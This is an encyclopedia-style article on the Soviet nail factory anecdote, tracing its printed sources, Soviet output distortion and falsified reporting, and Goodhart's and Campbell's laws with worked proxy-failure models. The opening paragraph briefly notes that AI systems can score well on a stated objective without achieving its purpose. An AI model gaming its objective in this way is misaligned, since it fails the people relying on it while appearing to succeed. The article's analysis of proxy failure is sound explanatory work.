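# The Soviet nail factory story and Goodhart's law

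## The story, its versions and its origins

The Soviet nail factory story is an anecdote about a factory that met its production plan by making useless nails. In the usual telling, Moscow first set the plan as a number of nails, and the factory made hundreds of thousands of tiny ones. Moscow then switched the plan to weight, and the factory made far fewer, enormous ones. Neither plan gave builders the ordinary nails they wanted in a range of sizes. Economists tell the story about central planning, and management writers tell it about performance targets. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to describe systems that score well on their stated objective without achieving its purpose. The story has become a common illustration of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The law's popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure when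 it becomes a target.

The earliest known printed versions of the story are a Soviet cartoon, probably from 1954, and a 1957 paragraph in an American news magazine. The two stories differ, and neither comes close to proving that the factory existed.

### Why a plan had to count something

In the Soviet Union, the state owned the factories and told them what to make. The American economist Robert Heilbroner describes how this planning worked in an encyclopedia entry on socialism, hosted by the economics website Econlib. Gosplan, the state planning agency, set general directives for the whole economy, and ministries broke these down into instructions for particular factories and farms. Managers and engineers at the bottom then sent back amendments and pleas, and after negotiation the Supreme Soviet voted the result into law. Heilbroner compares the finished plan to an immense order book.

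A plan target, the output a factory had to reach in a given period, could be a count of items, a weight or a sum in rubles. Time's *Russia*, a long 1964 article on the Soviet economy and its leaders, reported that planners nearly always used one of these three. The choice hardly matters for steel girders of one standard type. Nails, however, come in dozens of sizes, and a single target for all of them lets the factory choose the mix. Planners could in principle have set a separate target for each size, but they had a great many products to cover. Two Soviet economists whom Heilbroner cites, Nikolai Smelev and Vladimir Popov, complained that the price-setting committee alone had to keep track of some 24 million prices.

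Heilbroner (1993), in *Socialism*, an earlier text of the same entry, explains that managers earned bonuses for "overfulfilling" their objectives, so they pursued yards or tons and let quality slide. The plan target thus doubled as a success indicator, the measure by which superiors judged and rewarded a factory and its manager. The planners wanted nails in the sizes that builders need, and the number or weight of nails was only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. The tonnage leaving a nail factory is a decent guide to how well the factory serves builders while nobody is trying to push it up, but it becomes a worse guide once somebody's bonus depends on it.

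An invented example shows how a target in numbers can favour small nails and a target in weight large ones. If a factory has 10 tonnes of steel for the month and can make nails of 1 gram, 10 grams or 50 grams, the steel is enough for 10 million of the smallest, 1 million of the middle size or 200,000 of the largest. A manager with a target in numbers therefore makes the smallest. If steel is the only limit, a target in weight favours no size, since 10 tonnes of steel makes 10 tonnes of nails of any size. Weight favours big nails when machine time is the limit. A machine that can make a million nails a month of any size produces 1 tonne of the smallest, 10 tonnes of the middle size or 50 tonnes of the largest, so neither target favours the middle size. Real machines presumably run slower on thick wire, but it would take a fifty-fold slowdown to cancel the largest size's advantage over the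 smallest.

A target in rubles has a similar problem. If it counts the full value of what the factory ships, including the cost of materials, the factory can raise its score by using more expensive materials.

The nail story is an example of output distortion, in which real production shifts towards whatever scores best, at the expense of what people need. The factory makes the nails and reports its output truthfully. Soviet managers could also hit a target by claiming output they had never produced, which is false reporting (*pripiski* in Russian). The nail story is not evidence for or against that practice.

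### One enormous nail

The giant nail comes from a cartoon in *Krokodil* ("The Crocodile"), a Soviet satirical magazine. A worker asks a factory official who needs such a nail. In a translation on the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, the official replies, "This is irrelevant. It's important that we fulfilled the plan immediately." The Russian word translated as "immediately", *srazu*, can also mean "in one go", and the joke depends on this second meaning, because the single nail fulfils the whole plan.

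Neither line of the caption mentions weight. The reader has to infer that the plan was set in tons, because otherwise a single nail would fall far short of it. Soviet readers could evidently do this without help, which is a small piece of evidence about what they took for granted, though not about any factory.

The date is uncertain. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, citing what he calls several sources, gives issue no. 5 of 1954, page 5. Another date in circulation, about 1960, comes with no issue or page. The 1954 reference seems more reliable, if only because it can be checked against the issue itself, and it fits the magazine's calendar. *Krokodil* came out three times a month, and a library record dates no. 6 of 1953 to 28 February, so the fifth issue of 1954 would have come out around 20 February. The magazine has been digitised, so a subscriber could check the reference in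 a few minutes. In *The 'School for Laughter'*, a doctoral thesis on the magazine's satire between 1954 and 1964, Etty (2016) thanks the company EastView for access to the database.

Whatever its date, the cartoon supports only half of the story. The tiny nails, the earlier plan based on the number of nails and the change of target are not in the caption, so they need another source.

### A factory in Kuibyshev and a factory of gold

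The earliest known source for the small nails is a paragraph in *Newsweek* from 1957, which appears in the debate as a quotation posted by a user on Skeptics Stack Exchange. It places the factory in "Kubishev", on the Volga, which must be Kuibyshev, now called Samara. The manager's quota was set by number, and he proudly beat it by making only small nails. When the Construction Trust reported a shortage of large nails, the authorities changed the quota to weight, and the manager switched to making only large ones. The paragraph ends: "Seeing no quota advantage in medium nails, he had never made any."

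This is the whole story as people now tell it, with the important difference that nothing in it is physically absurd. The large nails are just large, and no giant nail hangs in the workshop. The remark about medium nails is exactly what the arithmetic predicts, so it could have come from a real manager with these incentives or from one invented to explain them.

The *Newsweek* paragraph is weak evidence. It gives a city and a customer's complaint, but no name for the factory or the manager, no year and no hint of the magazine's source. One sceptical user of the site asked whether the magazine even presented the case as current, and suggested that it might have repeated a legend without checking it because the nails were a side point in a longer article. That is speculation, but the quoted lines don't rule it out.

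Seven years later, Time told the story without giving the factory's location. It wrote that if planners measure a nail factory's output in millions of nails, the factory concentrates on the smallest sizes, and if they measure it by weight, the factory makes only big ones. It added that with a quota in rubles, Russia would have "its first Solid Gold Nail Factory". The article has Khrushchev in power and Leonid Brezhnev as president, and it mentions Brezhnev's trip to Iran "last November", which puts it in the first half of 1964.

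*Time* wrote all of this in the conditional. It did not claim that any nail factory had done these things, and the golden one is openly a joke. The next paragraph of the article describes a specific case. The Moscow Cable Factory, it reported, had cut its copper consumption by 260 tons, and then found that its 1963 plan required 590 tons more waste metal than it could deliver without making scrap on purpose. The authorities fined it the equivalent of $102,000. Compared with this report, which gives a name, a year and amounts, the nail factory looks like an illustration that the writer expected readers to accept on its logic alone.

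### Cranes, medals and an eyewitness

Later tellings mostly go back to the cartoon, but they describe it differently. Heilbroner's Econlib encyclopedia entry presents the nail as a famous cartoon rather than a real event, with a manager proudly displaying a single gigantic nail that hangs from a crane. A web page shared by users of Skeptics Stack Exchange traces the nail story to an article by Heilbroner in the *New Yorker* of 10 September 1990. The article does exist, as the Econlib entry lists it under the title "After Communism", and Reason's *Magazines* (1990), a press review, described it that December as a comparison of two economists of the 1930s who had disagreed about whether socialism could work. The claim that it contained the nail story remains second-hand.

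The economist Paul Craig Roberts, in a memoir quoted on the same site, remembers two giant cranes and the manager receiving the Order of Lenin, the highest Soviet decoration, for exceeding his tonnage. No medal appears in the caption. The sociology writer Myles Kelleher, also quoted there, has one crane, links the cartoon to the small nails, which he calls "pinlike", and describes the factory as hypothetical, as *Time* had done.

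By 2009 the medal from the cartoon was being described as something a person had seen. Under an Econlib blog post about Soviet shoes, one reader passed on a comment from another blog. According to the commenter, an economics professor who had once taught them visited the Soviet Union and saw the manager of a nail plant being given the Order of Lenin for making thousand-pound nails. The reader's account is therefore third-hand. Another reader said that it sounded like the old joke about the Soviets building the world's biggest microchip. A third had heard in the late 1960s, from a visiting Polish student, about a cartoon of a giant nail on a flatbed rail car. That may be the *Krokodil* drawing misremembered, or it may be a different drawing.

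It is hard to believe that the professor's nail existed. A thousand-pound nail has no conceivable use, no ordinary nail machine could make one, and Roberts gives the Order of Lenin as a detail from a cartoon. Someone seems to have heard a joke and later remembered it as a report. This doesn't show that the *Newsweek* paragraph began the same way, but it does show that the story is prone to being misremembered like this.

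### What Krokodil was for

The publishing house of *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published *Krokodil*, and the library record for the 1953 issue gives a print run of 350,000. Chervyakov, in *«Must strike with laughter»*, calls it the country's largest satirical magazine and a key part of the propaganda machine. But Etty reads the cartoons as affirming and criticising official positions at the same time, with both readers and artists helping to test how far the criticism could go.

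The magazine *Krokodil* often criticised factory managers. In *Constructing a «Manager» Negative Image on Pages of Magazine «Krokodil» in 1953–1964*, Klinova and Trofimov (2017) went through all 432 issues from those twelve years and counted 1,770 items that criticised people who ran the economy. About 55% of these accused them of harming it through waste, red tape or doctored figures, and most of those accusations (607 items) were against local managers, such as factory directors and the chairmen of collective farms. For 1954, Klinova and Trofimov (2020), in *Советский руководитель* ("The Soviet Manager"), list 57 such items about local managers and 18 about officials at the centre.

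In their 2020 study the two historians add that this criticism was never systemic. However large the problem, the magazine blamed a particular manager, usually a local one. The nail cartoon fits the pattern. Its target is an official who doesn't care whether anyone can use his nail, and a loyal reader could laugh at him and conclude that the factory needed a better manager. Heilbroner and Roberts took the same drawing as a criticism of planning itself.

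A joke like this shows that the problem was familiar, since readers had to know about plans set in tons to find it funny. It also shows that the editors thought the subject safe, and perhaps useful, to mock. It can't show how common the problem was. Klinova and Trofimov compared the magazine with letters of complaint from ordinary citizens and found quite different grievances. The citizens wrote mainly about theft, unfairness and rude bosses, had much less to say about waste and hardly mentioned doctored figures. *Krokodil* emphasised the faults that the authorities wanted to correct, so the number of jokes about a fault is a poor guide to how many factories had it.

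The drawing also cannot be treated as a report, since its caption names nobody. The magazine did publish reports. One from 1953 named M. S. Sorotokin, the head of a mine-building trust, who had telegraphed Moscow that his plan was 100% complete when it was not. The article put the overstatement at nearly a million rubles.

### Joke or report?

One answer on Skeptics Stack Exchange calls the story "pretty clearly a joke grown into an urban legend". On this reading, *Krokodil* printed a gag and each retelling made it sound a little more factual, eventually adding a city on the Volga and a professor who had seen the medal. Other users objected that this gets the order wrong, because a cartoonist who draws one giant nail may well be exaggerating something true, such as a factory that made only large nails because its plan was in tons. The magazine had plenty of material to exaggerate. It received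 100,000 letters from readers in 1960 alone, and readers regularly told it about shoddy producers and people who padded their reports, whom it could then satirize.

If the cartoon appeared in about 1960, it cannot be the source of the paragraph *Newsweek* printed in 1957, and the legend theory would need an older joke that nobody has produced. If it appeared in 1954, as seems likely, it could have started the story, but the two don't match well. Someone would have had to shrink the giant nail to an ordinary large one, invent the small nails and the change of quota, and add a city and an unhappy construction trust. Jokes do pick up detail as they are retold, but these changes would also have made the joke less funny, which doesn't usually happen.

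The two halves of the story probably have different histories. The single giant nail is a joke, and every trace of it leads back to a drawing. The switch from small nails to large ones may have happened, but it is unconfirmed, and the only evidence is a report in one American magazine that gave no source. Nobody in the debate has produced a record from Kuibyshev that would confirm the switch, such as a nail plan in thousands of pieces one year and in tons the next, or the construction trust's letter of complaint.

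## Whether Soviet factories behaved this way

Soviet glassworks behaved much as the nail factory does in the story. *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962), a chapter of an American study of Soviet industrial growth, takes the history from the economist Gregory Grossman. In the early 1930s planners set targets for glass in tons, a convenient unit because they already measured the raw materials by weight. The factories responded by making the thickest and heaviest sheet glass and glassware. Glass ran short, while scarce alkali went into needlessly thick panes. In April 1934 the government changed the unit by special resolution, to square metres for window glass and to the number of pieces for glassware. Window glass then apparently got thinner and thinner. By the 1950s it averaged about 2 millimetres thick, and roughly a third of the flat glass sent to building sites seems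 to have arrived broken.

The targets were one of several causes. Trouble mastering a new continuous process for sheet glass also led to thick panes at the works, and careless handling broke some of the thin ones. Still, unlike the nail story, the glass case has a dated government order and a reported change in the product after it.

### Steel, sofas and chemical equipment

Alec Nove, a British historian of the Soviet economy, collected more cases. Mills made steel sheet too heavy because their plan was in tons, and orders for thin sheet put them at risk of missing it. Paper came out too thick. Lorries made useless journeys because their plan was in ton-kilometres, the weight carried multiplied by the distance. Khrushchev complained that chandeliers were heavy because the plans were in tons, and that furniture makers produced oversized sofas because this was the easiest way to fulfil a plan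 in rubles (Nove cites *Pravda*, 2 July 1959). Nove called such examples "semi-anecdotal", which seems fair, as most of them come without a factory or a year.

At least one case is tied to a specific town. *Planning Problems in the USSR*, a book quoted by a user in the online debate about the nails, describes a chemical equipment factory in Tambov. Its output was measured by weight, so it avoided switching to better models, which were lighter. An outsider would have more trouble noticing the absence of these better models than noticing a giant nail.

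The best figures come from a July 1955 speech by the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that Nutter and colleagues quote. The Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy had beaten its 1954 plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tons but fallen short by 155,000 tons on special steel sections, 85,000 tons on rolled wire (used to make nails, among other things) and 25,000 tons on wheels. Its other rolled products must therefore have exceeded the plan by a combined 438,000 tons. So a ministry could beat its total while its customers went without products in short supply. The figures don't prove intent, because a mill without the right equipment would show the same pattern as one chasing easy tonnage.

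Evidence about nail factories in particular is harder to find. The obvious places to look are three early studies of Soviet managers: David Granick's *Management of the Industrial Firm in the USSR* (1954), Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) and Nove's *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958). Nobody in the online debate cites any of them for nails, so it is unclear whether they mention a nail factory. Berliner's book came out in the same year as the *Newsweek* paragraph, so it is worth checking as a possible source.

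### Lying about output

A manager who could not make enough goods of any kind to reach the target could still report goods that did not exist, and the temptation was strong. Berliner found that missing the monthly plan by one percentage point cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and occasionally much more. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) used court and Communist Party records to study how managers falsified reports between 1943 and 1962.

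Some producers reported output before they had finished it. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, although it finished the work only on 15 September. It did the same the next month and won third prize in a national competition between factories, after which its workers began to grumble. Others counted the same goods twice. In December 1958 officials in a rural district north of Moscow saw that they would miss their plan for dairy products, so they sent farm agents to buy them up in the shops of Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these products to the state a second time.

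False reporting and output distortion are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, although they lacked floors, plastering, water or heating, and some had no roof. The production was partly real, since the buildings existed, but the statement that they were complete was a lie.

Harrison draws on two sets of cases. A secret decree of July 1946 led to 160 trials, and the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members, looked into 101 cases over two decades and found 88 proven. These are tiny numbers for a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, but Harrison concludes that petty fraud was pervasive. Former Soviet officials and managers told earlier researchers that small lies were routine and large ones dangerous, yet most of the cases on file are large, averaging more than a fifth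 of the plan where the records give a figure. Harrison infers that the small ones went unrecorded. He estimates that perhaps one minor fraud in a thousand reached the files, using a ratio from surveys in which scientists admit to minor misconduct seventeen times as often as to fabricating data. The interviews are better evidence than this estimate, which depends on how comparable Soviet factory directors are to modern scientists.

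Punishment depended mostly on timing. During the crackdown after the 1946 decree, courts convicted 242 of the first 249 defendants, usually sent offenders to prison and passed four death sentences. In normal years, four out of five of the party's proven cases ended with a transfer to another post or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no link between the size of a fraud and the penalty.

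The largest scandal combined both kinds of cheating. Khrushchev wanted the country to match American meat consumption by 1965, and the party leader of Ryazan province, Aleksei Larionov, made extravagant promises to help. Farms distorted output by slaughtering livestock, including horses, on a massive scale. Officials also counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces and counted future deliveries as already made. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. Harrison argues that the lying did less harm than an honest attempt to meet the plan, which would have meant killing even more animals and leaving consumers worse off later.

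### Buyers who could refuse

A factory can keep making useless nails only if somebody has to take them. Ordinary Soviet buyers usually had to, because they could not switch suppliers. They could sue, but this was slow and might antagonise the only factory that made what they needed. Every factory had its own inspection department, but it answered to the director. At one arms factory before the war, the chief inspector refused to pass defective goods without the director's written order. The director gave way and sacked him two months later.

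That case comes from *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison 2006), a study of how the Soviet armed forces bought weapons from the late 1920s to the late 1940s. Military purchasing is a good test of how much a determined buyer could achieve, because no other buyer in the country was as powerful. The defence ministry stationed inspectors, called military agents, inside the factories, paid them itself, and gave them the right to refuse substandard goods. By 1940 the agents and their staff numbered 20,281.

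Military agents used their right to reject factory output. In the first nine months of 1940, one munitions factory made 6.6 million shell cases. Its own inspectors scrapped 2.74%, and the military agent then scrapped another 10.5%. At two arms factories in 1946 and 1947, the agents rejected more than 40% of output. In early 1934, the Tula gun factory had to present 3,000 carbines for acceptance a total of 23,000 times, almost eight times each on average.

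But the agents could not refuse everything, because the army needed weapons. At one of the main wartime tank factories, only 7% of the tanks that the agent accepted in 1942 were free of defects, rising to 49% by 1945. Across the industry, the army eventually accepted 99% of the tanks supplied in July 1943. The army was even laxer about boots. A 1937 audit found that at some factories up to half of the footwear that agents had passed was substandard. The agents also went along with false reports of deliveries, since they cared more about quality than about deadlines and could give way on deadlines in return for better quality.

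Markevich and Harrison explain the compromise with a small model. The army expects each batch to be better than the last by γ, and it rejects a share of output equal to β times any shortfall. Industry responds by raising quality above its preferred level by α times the previous rejection rate. Once quality settles, the army still rejects a share βγ of output, and quality is αβγ above industry's preferred level.

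Suppose, with invented numbers, that the army expects quality to improve by 10 points each time and rejects 2% of output for every point short of that, and that each 10% rejected raises quality by 2 points. The army then rejects a fifth of all output indefinitely, and the weapons are only 4 points better than they would have been without any rejections. The army can demand more, but it cannot reject more than it receives, and if αβ exceeds one half, quality swings ever more widely and never settles.

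The study deals with defects, whereas the nail story is about sizes, and a factory with a fixed tank design can't choose to build tiny tanks. But the difference in the buyers' power still matters. The army had thousands of inspectors and a right of refusal, and it still got a mixed result. The construction trust in *Newsweek*'s account needed large nails and could only report the shortage.

### A new target each time

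Planners knew about these distortions and kept adjusting the targets. Nove describes how they made bonuses depend on total output and on the assortment plan, which set amounts for particular types of product. They also added targets for costs and wages, and tried a measure of the value a factory added in processing. Each had side effects. Pressure to cut costs, for instance, often made it harder to improve products. Adding targets also made more work for planners and made conflicts between targets more likely, but when there were fewer targets, factories tended to drop whatever was left out. If frying pans or electric irons were not in the plan, factories switched their capacity to products that were.

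The 1965 reform, which Premier Alexei Kosygin championed, shifted the emphasis from gross output to sales and profitability. In principle, nails that nobody bought would no longer count toward a factory's target. But a sales target only pushes a factory to make what customers want if they can refuse its goods, and in a shortage most customers bought what was available. Profit was a flawed measure too, because the state still set prices. The most profitable nail was the size with the highest official price relative to its cost, which might not be the size builders needed.

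The change was also smaller than it sounds. Before the reform, industrial targets were already usually set in rubles at fixed plan prices, as Harrison notes, so Khrushchev's sofas are perhaps a more typical case than his chandeliers. Factories judged on sales and profits at official prices still had much of the old incentive to choose products according to the price list.

Early figures on the reform's success were hard to interpret. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet text on the reform's results, warned against comparing the profits of factories under the new system with those of the rest, because only the most efficient factories had transferred so far. Their profits would have looked better even without the reform. In 1977 Nove still described Soviet sheet steel as notoriously heavy and thick.

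### How typical were these cases?

People online disagree about what the nail story shows about the Soviet economy as a whole. Some object that the funny stories make Soviet industry seem hopeless, when its output multiplied over the century. Others answer that the output totals are misleading because they count a useless nail as much as a useful one. Western agencies such as the CIA tried to leave worthless goods out of their estimates, but they could hardly have corrected for an economy that made twice as many shirts and half as many shoes as people wanted.

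Nove sided partly with the first camp. In a 1956 article that Nutter and colleagues quote, he warned that it was easy to assemble complaints from the Soviet press into a picture of chaos. The authorities often published complaints as part of a campaign against one industry or minister, and Western firms hid the kinds of failures that Soviet newspapers printed. Nove reported that hotel door handles came off in his hand, but he could not judge Soviet locomotives by them, because "Door handles have no priority." Nutter and colleagues thought the warning slightly too strong. Complaints about many different products tended to appear together when industry was struggling to meet its plans, which a campaign against one industry would not explain. They thought factories under pressure let quality slip, which made the output figures look better than they should in bad years.

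Their long-run figures suggest how much the totals could mislead. A ton of Soviet coal in 1955 gave 12% less heat than a ton in 1913, largely because mines were producing more lignite, a cheap and poor fuel. Tonnage therefore overstated the growth in heat by about 14%. The quality of soap fell much further. Its content of fatty acids, the part that makes it soap, dropped from about 85% before the revolution to about 40% in 1930. Soviet statisticians allowed for this by converting output to a standard soap with 40% fatty acids. For cement, simple tonnage understated the improvement, because output of better grades grew faster than that of poor ones between 1928 and 1937.

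The choice of prices made a bigger difference than most of these corrections. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* describes how Soviet planners worked in the "unchanged" prices of 1926/27 from 1928 to 1950. These prices gave heavy weight to the industries that later grew fastest. The American economist Abram Bergson put Soviet growth between 1928 and 1937 at 5.5% a year in 1937 prices but 11.9% in 1928 prices. Over nine years, the first rate adds about 60% to output and the second about 175%, even though both use the same physical output figures. Harrison thinks false reporting is unlikely to have biased long-run growth rates, though it may have distorted the figures for particular years.

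Even the lower of Bergson's growth rates is fast, so the first camp is right that the stories are a poor guide to how much the Soviet economy grew. *The Plans That Failed*, a 2025 article in the journal *Catalyst*, also takes the growth seriously. It describes an economy that by Khrushchev's time was "delivering on the basics", while washing machines, televisions and cars remained hard to get.

The second camp's objection still holds, because neither growth rates nor corrections for quality show whether factories made the wrong sizes, as the nail factory did. Builders may be unable to get the nails they need even when the total tonnage is accurate and every nail is well made.

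## What the story illustrates: Goodhart's law and related ideas

Charles Goodhart was writing about money when he stated his law. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were beginning to set targets for a monetary aggregate, the total amount of money in the economy under some definition of money. Their goal was to control inflation, so each bank chose the aggregate that had so far had the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

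Goodhart gives a short first-person history of the law in *Goodhart's law* (2018). The oil shock and a property crash had shaken economies in 1973 and 1974, so some weakening of statistical relationships was no surprise. But the breakdown seemed worst for the monetary aggregates that central banks had picked as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he therefore proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and never expected people to use it seriously.

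The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examinations, which distinguish less well between students as good results come to be expected. Her wording leaves out the statistical regularity and the central bank, and it is loose enough to cover almost any target that goes wrong.

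### Campbell's nails

Campbell's law is similar to Goodhart's law and has a direct connection to nails. It comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper by the American social psychologist Donald Campbell. He warned that the more people use a numerical indicator to make social decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Campbell described these effects as two separate laws, but they are now known together as Campbell's law.

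His police example shows both kinds of corruption. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, which corrupts the indicator. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed, which corrupts justice.

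Campbell mentions the nails a page or so later, as evidence that the problem may be universal. He writes that the value, weight and number of a factory's products were useful summaries of its output until they became official goals. A factory judged on weight would then make only its heaviest item, "e.g., the largest nails in a nail factory", and one judged on number would make only the easiest item, such as the smallest nails. He cites Granick's and Berliner's books on Soviet managers for all of this. The citation covers the whole literature on production goals, so it does not establish that either book mentions nails, and the "e.g." suggests that the nails may be only an illustration.

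Campbell's law fits the story better than Goodhart's. Goodhart had a relationship in past data that later failed, but the story doesn't include how well the number of nails tracked builders' needs before the plan. The story is about what the factory does, which is the subject of the second half of Campbell's law. The first half applies less well, because the factory counts its nails honestly. Manheim (2020) makes the same distinction in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writing that Campbell studied how people exploit a measure, while Goodhart studied how conclusions from old data fail when the rules change. Manheim also thinks Campbell probably had the idea first. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974.

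Campbell also reports an American case that resembles the nail story, taken from the sociologist Peter Blau. Staff at an employment office who were rated by the number of cases they handled rushed through interviews that did little good. When the office instead rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

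Goodhart notes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who have set a target want to see it met, so they may go easy on people they know are manipulating the result. This suits the Soviet setting, where a ministry with its own tonnage target had little reason to complain about heavy nails.

### A plant with a million seconds

These ideas can be checked with an invented nail plant that has 1,000,000 seconds of machine time and plenty of steel. A small nail takes 1 second and weighs 2 grams, a medium nail takes 2 seconds and weighs 10 grams, and a large nail takes 4 seconds and weighs 50 grams. Builders need 300,000 small nails, 200,000 medium and 75,000 large, and making all of these would take exactly the time available.

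| What the plant makes | Number of nails | Weight | Machine time spent on nails that builders need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only small | 1,000,000 | 2,000 kg | 30% |
| Only medium | 500,000 | 5,000 kg | 40% |
| Only large | 250,000 | 12,500 kg | 30% |
| What builders need | 575,000 | 6,350 kg | 100% |

As in the earlier example, the plant makes only small nails when its target is the number of nails and only large ones when its target is their total weight, although medium nails would serve builders best if it could make only one size. The mix that builders need scores poorly on both measures, with a little over half the maximum number of nails the plant could make and about half the maximum weight.

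Under a plan in rubles, the nails the plant makes depend on their prices. If small, medium and large nails sell in the ratio 1:2:4, every size earns the same per second and the manager has no reason to prefer any of them. At any other ratio, the manager picks whichever size pays most per second. For instance, if a medium nail sells for 2.5 times as much as a small one and a large nail for 4 times as much as a small one, the plant makes only medium nails. The solid gold nail in *Time*'s joke is an extreme case.

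Even the 1:2:4 ratio is fragile, because if changing sizes takes this plant even a minute, the manager does best by making only one size. Campbell writes that factories judged on value would make a single product to avoid stopping production to retool. In a market, a shortage of medium nails would tend to raise their price until somebody found them worth making, but the state set Soviet factories' prices.

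### Does the number stop being a good measure?

*The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argues that the number and weight of nails were good guides to what planners wanted until they became targets. A commenter called taw objected to using the nails as an example of Goodhart's law. taw argued that if every factory switches from medium nails to tiny ones, the factories that make the most nails still make the most valuable output, so the correlation between number and value stays very high.

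The invented plant shows that taw is right about this. Suppose there are three such plants, one half the size of the original, one the same size and one twice as big, each supplying a district whose needs are proportional to its capacity. If the plan sets targets by number of nails, they make 500,000, 1,000,000 and 2,000,000 small nails. Builders can use 30% of each plant's output (150,000, 300,000 and 600,000 nails), so the correlation between nails made and nails used is perfect. A planner can still find out which plant contributes most by counting nails.

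A planner who uses the number of nails to judge whether things have improved gets the wrong answer. Suppose the original plant used to make the mix of nails that builders need. Its output has since risen by 74%, from 575,000 nails to 1,000,000, but the number that builders can use has fallen by 48%, from 575,000 to 300,000. The number of nails is therefore still a good measure for comparing factories, but no longer for comparing this year with last year. All three plants spend their time on the wrong nails, and because they do so equally, a correlation between factories doesn't show the problem.

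The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed misdirected effort of this kind in 1991, in a model of a worker with several tasks. The employer cannot observe effort, only imperfect measures of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measure. A worker who divides effort between two tasks puts more into each until the extra pay only just makes up for the extra burden. When the tasks compete for the same hours, an hour is equally burdensome on either, so the worker puts all the effort into the task that pays better. An employer who wants both tasks done has to make them pay equally.

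In the nail plant, the tasks are making small, medium and large nails. Under a plan that counts nails, a second of work earns the manager credit for one small nail, half a medium nail or a quarter of a large one. The 1:2:4 prices make a second of work pay the same for all three sizes.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered a task that the employer cannot measure at all. Any reward for the measurable task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one, so the best contract may be a flat wage. This works only if the worker will make some effort without a bonus. A nail factory manager on a flat salary would have no reason to favour small nails and could make what builders order, but would also earn nothing extra by working faster.

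This matters for taw's other point, that a simple, flawed incentive can be better than an accurate but complicated one. Under a target for the number of nails, the plant spends 30% of its machine time on nails that builders need. A plant on a flat salary that makes the right mix at half speed spends the equivalent of 50%, so the salary is better. At a quarter of full speed, the figure falls to 25% and the target is better. The nail story leaves out this comparison because it doesn't include how much the factory would have made without a target.

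*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) uses this theory of several tasks in a model of competition in fields such as science and medicine. It represents the proxy and the goal as two directions. Effort aimed purely at the proxy helps the goal if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, does nothing for it at 90 degrees and harms it beyond that. In the nail plant, the angle is below 90 degrees for the first 300,000 small nails, which help builders, and 90 degrees for the other 700,000, which do nothing for them.

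### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four types, which can occur together. In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. In an example from Manheim, height correlates with skill at basketball, but the best players are unlikely to be the very tallest people. This type has little to do with the nail story, in which nobody mistakes a factory's luck for good performance.

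The extremal type occurs when somebody pushes a proxy so far that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The nail story fits this type fairly well. If factories make a normal range of sizes, more nails probably mean better-supplied builders, but a plant that makes a million small nails and nothing else is far outside that range.

In the causal type, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who alters students' marks raises the marks without teaching the students anything. Making smaller nails raises the count in much the same way, but in the story the manager does this, not the planner.

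That makes the story mainly an example of the adversarial type, in which somebody with different aims causes the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, along with the "cobra effect". The name comes from a story that may be no better documented than the nail story, in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In their model, the person in charge rewards a measure, and the person being rewarded finds something that affects it and had previously stayed constant or gone unnoticed. In the nail factory, this is the size of the nails. A planner used to factories making a customary mix of sizes would see no need to specify one.

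taw's objection causes trouble for this classification, because Manheim and Garrabrant define all four types by the collapse of a statistical relationship. By that definition, the nail story is an example if one compares the same factory before and after the plan, but it may not be if one compares factories with each other.

### When more becomes worse

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper assumes that the measure M equals the goal G plus an error ξ unrelated to G, and that someone keeps only the candidates with the highest M, becoming more and more selective.

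The outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If the goal and the errors both follow the normal bell curve, choosing higher scores keeps improving the goal, although the correlation between M and G among the top candidates shrinks extremely slowly towards zero. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common, the goal improves up to a point and then stays flat, which is the weak form. The strong form appears when the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, which makes enormous errors much more common. As selection gets stronger, the average goal rises, peaks and then falls back to its level without selection. This happens because an extremely high score almost always reflects an enormous error, which a poor candidate is as likely to have as a good one.

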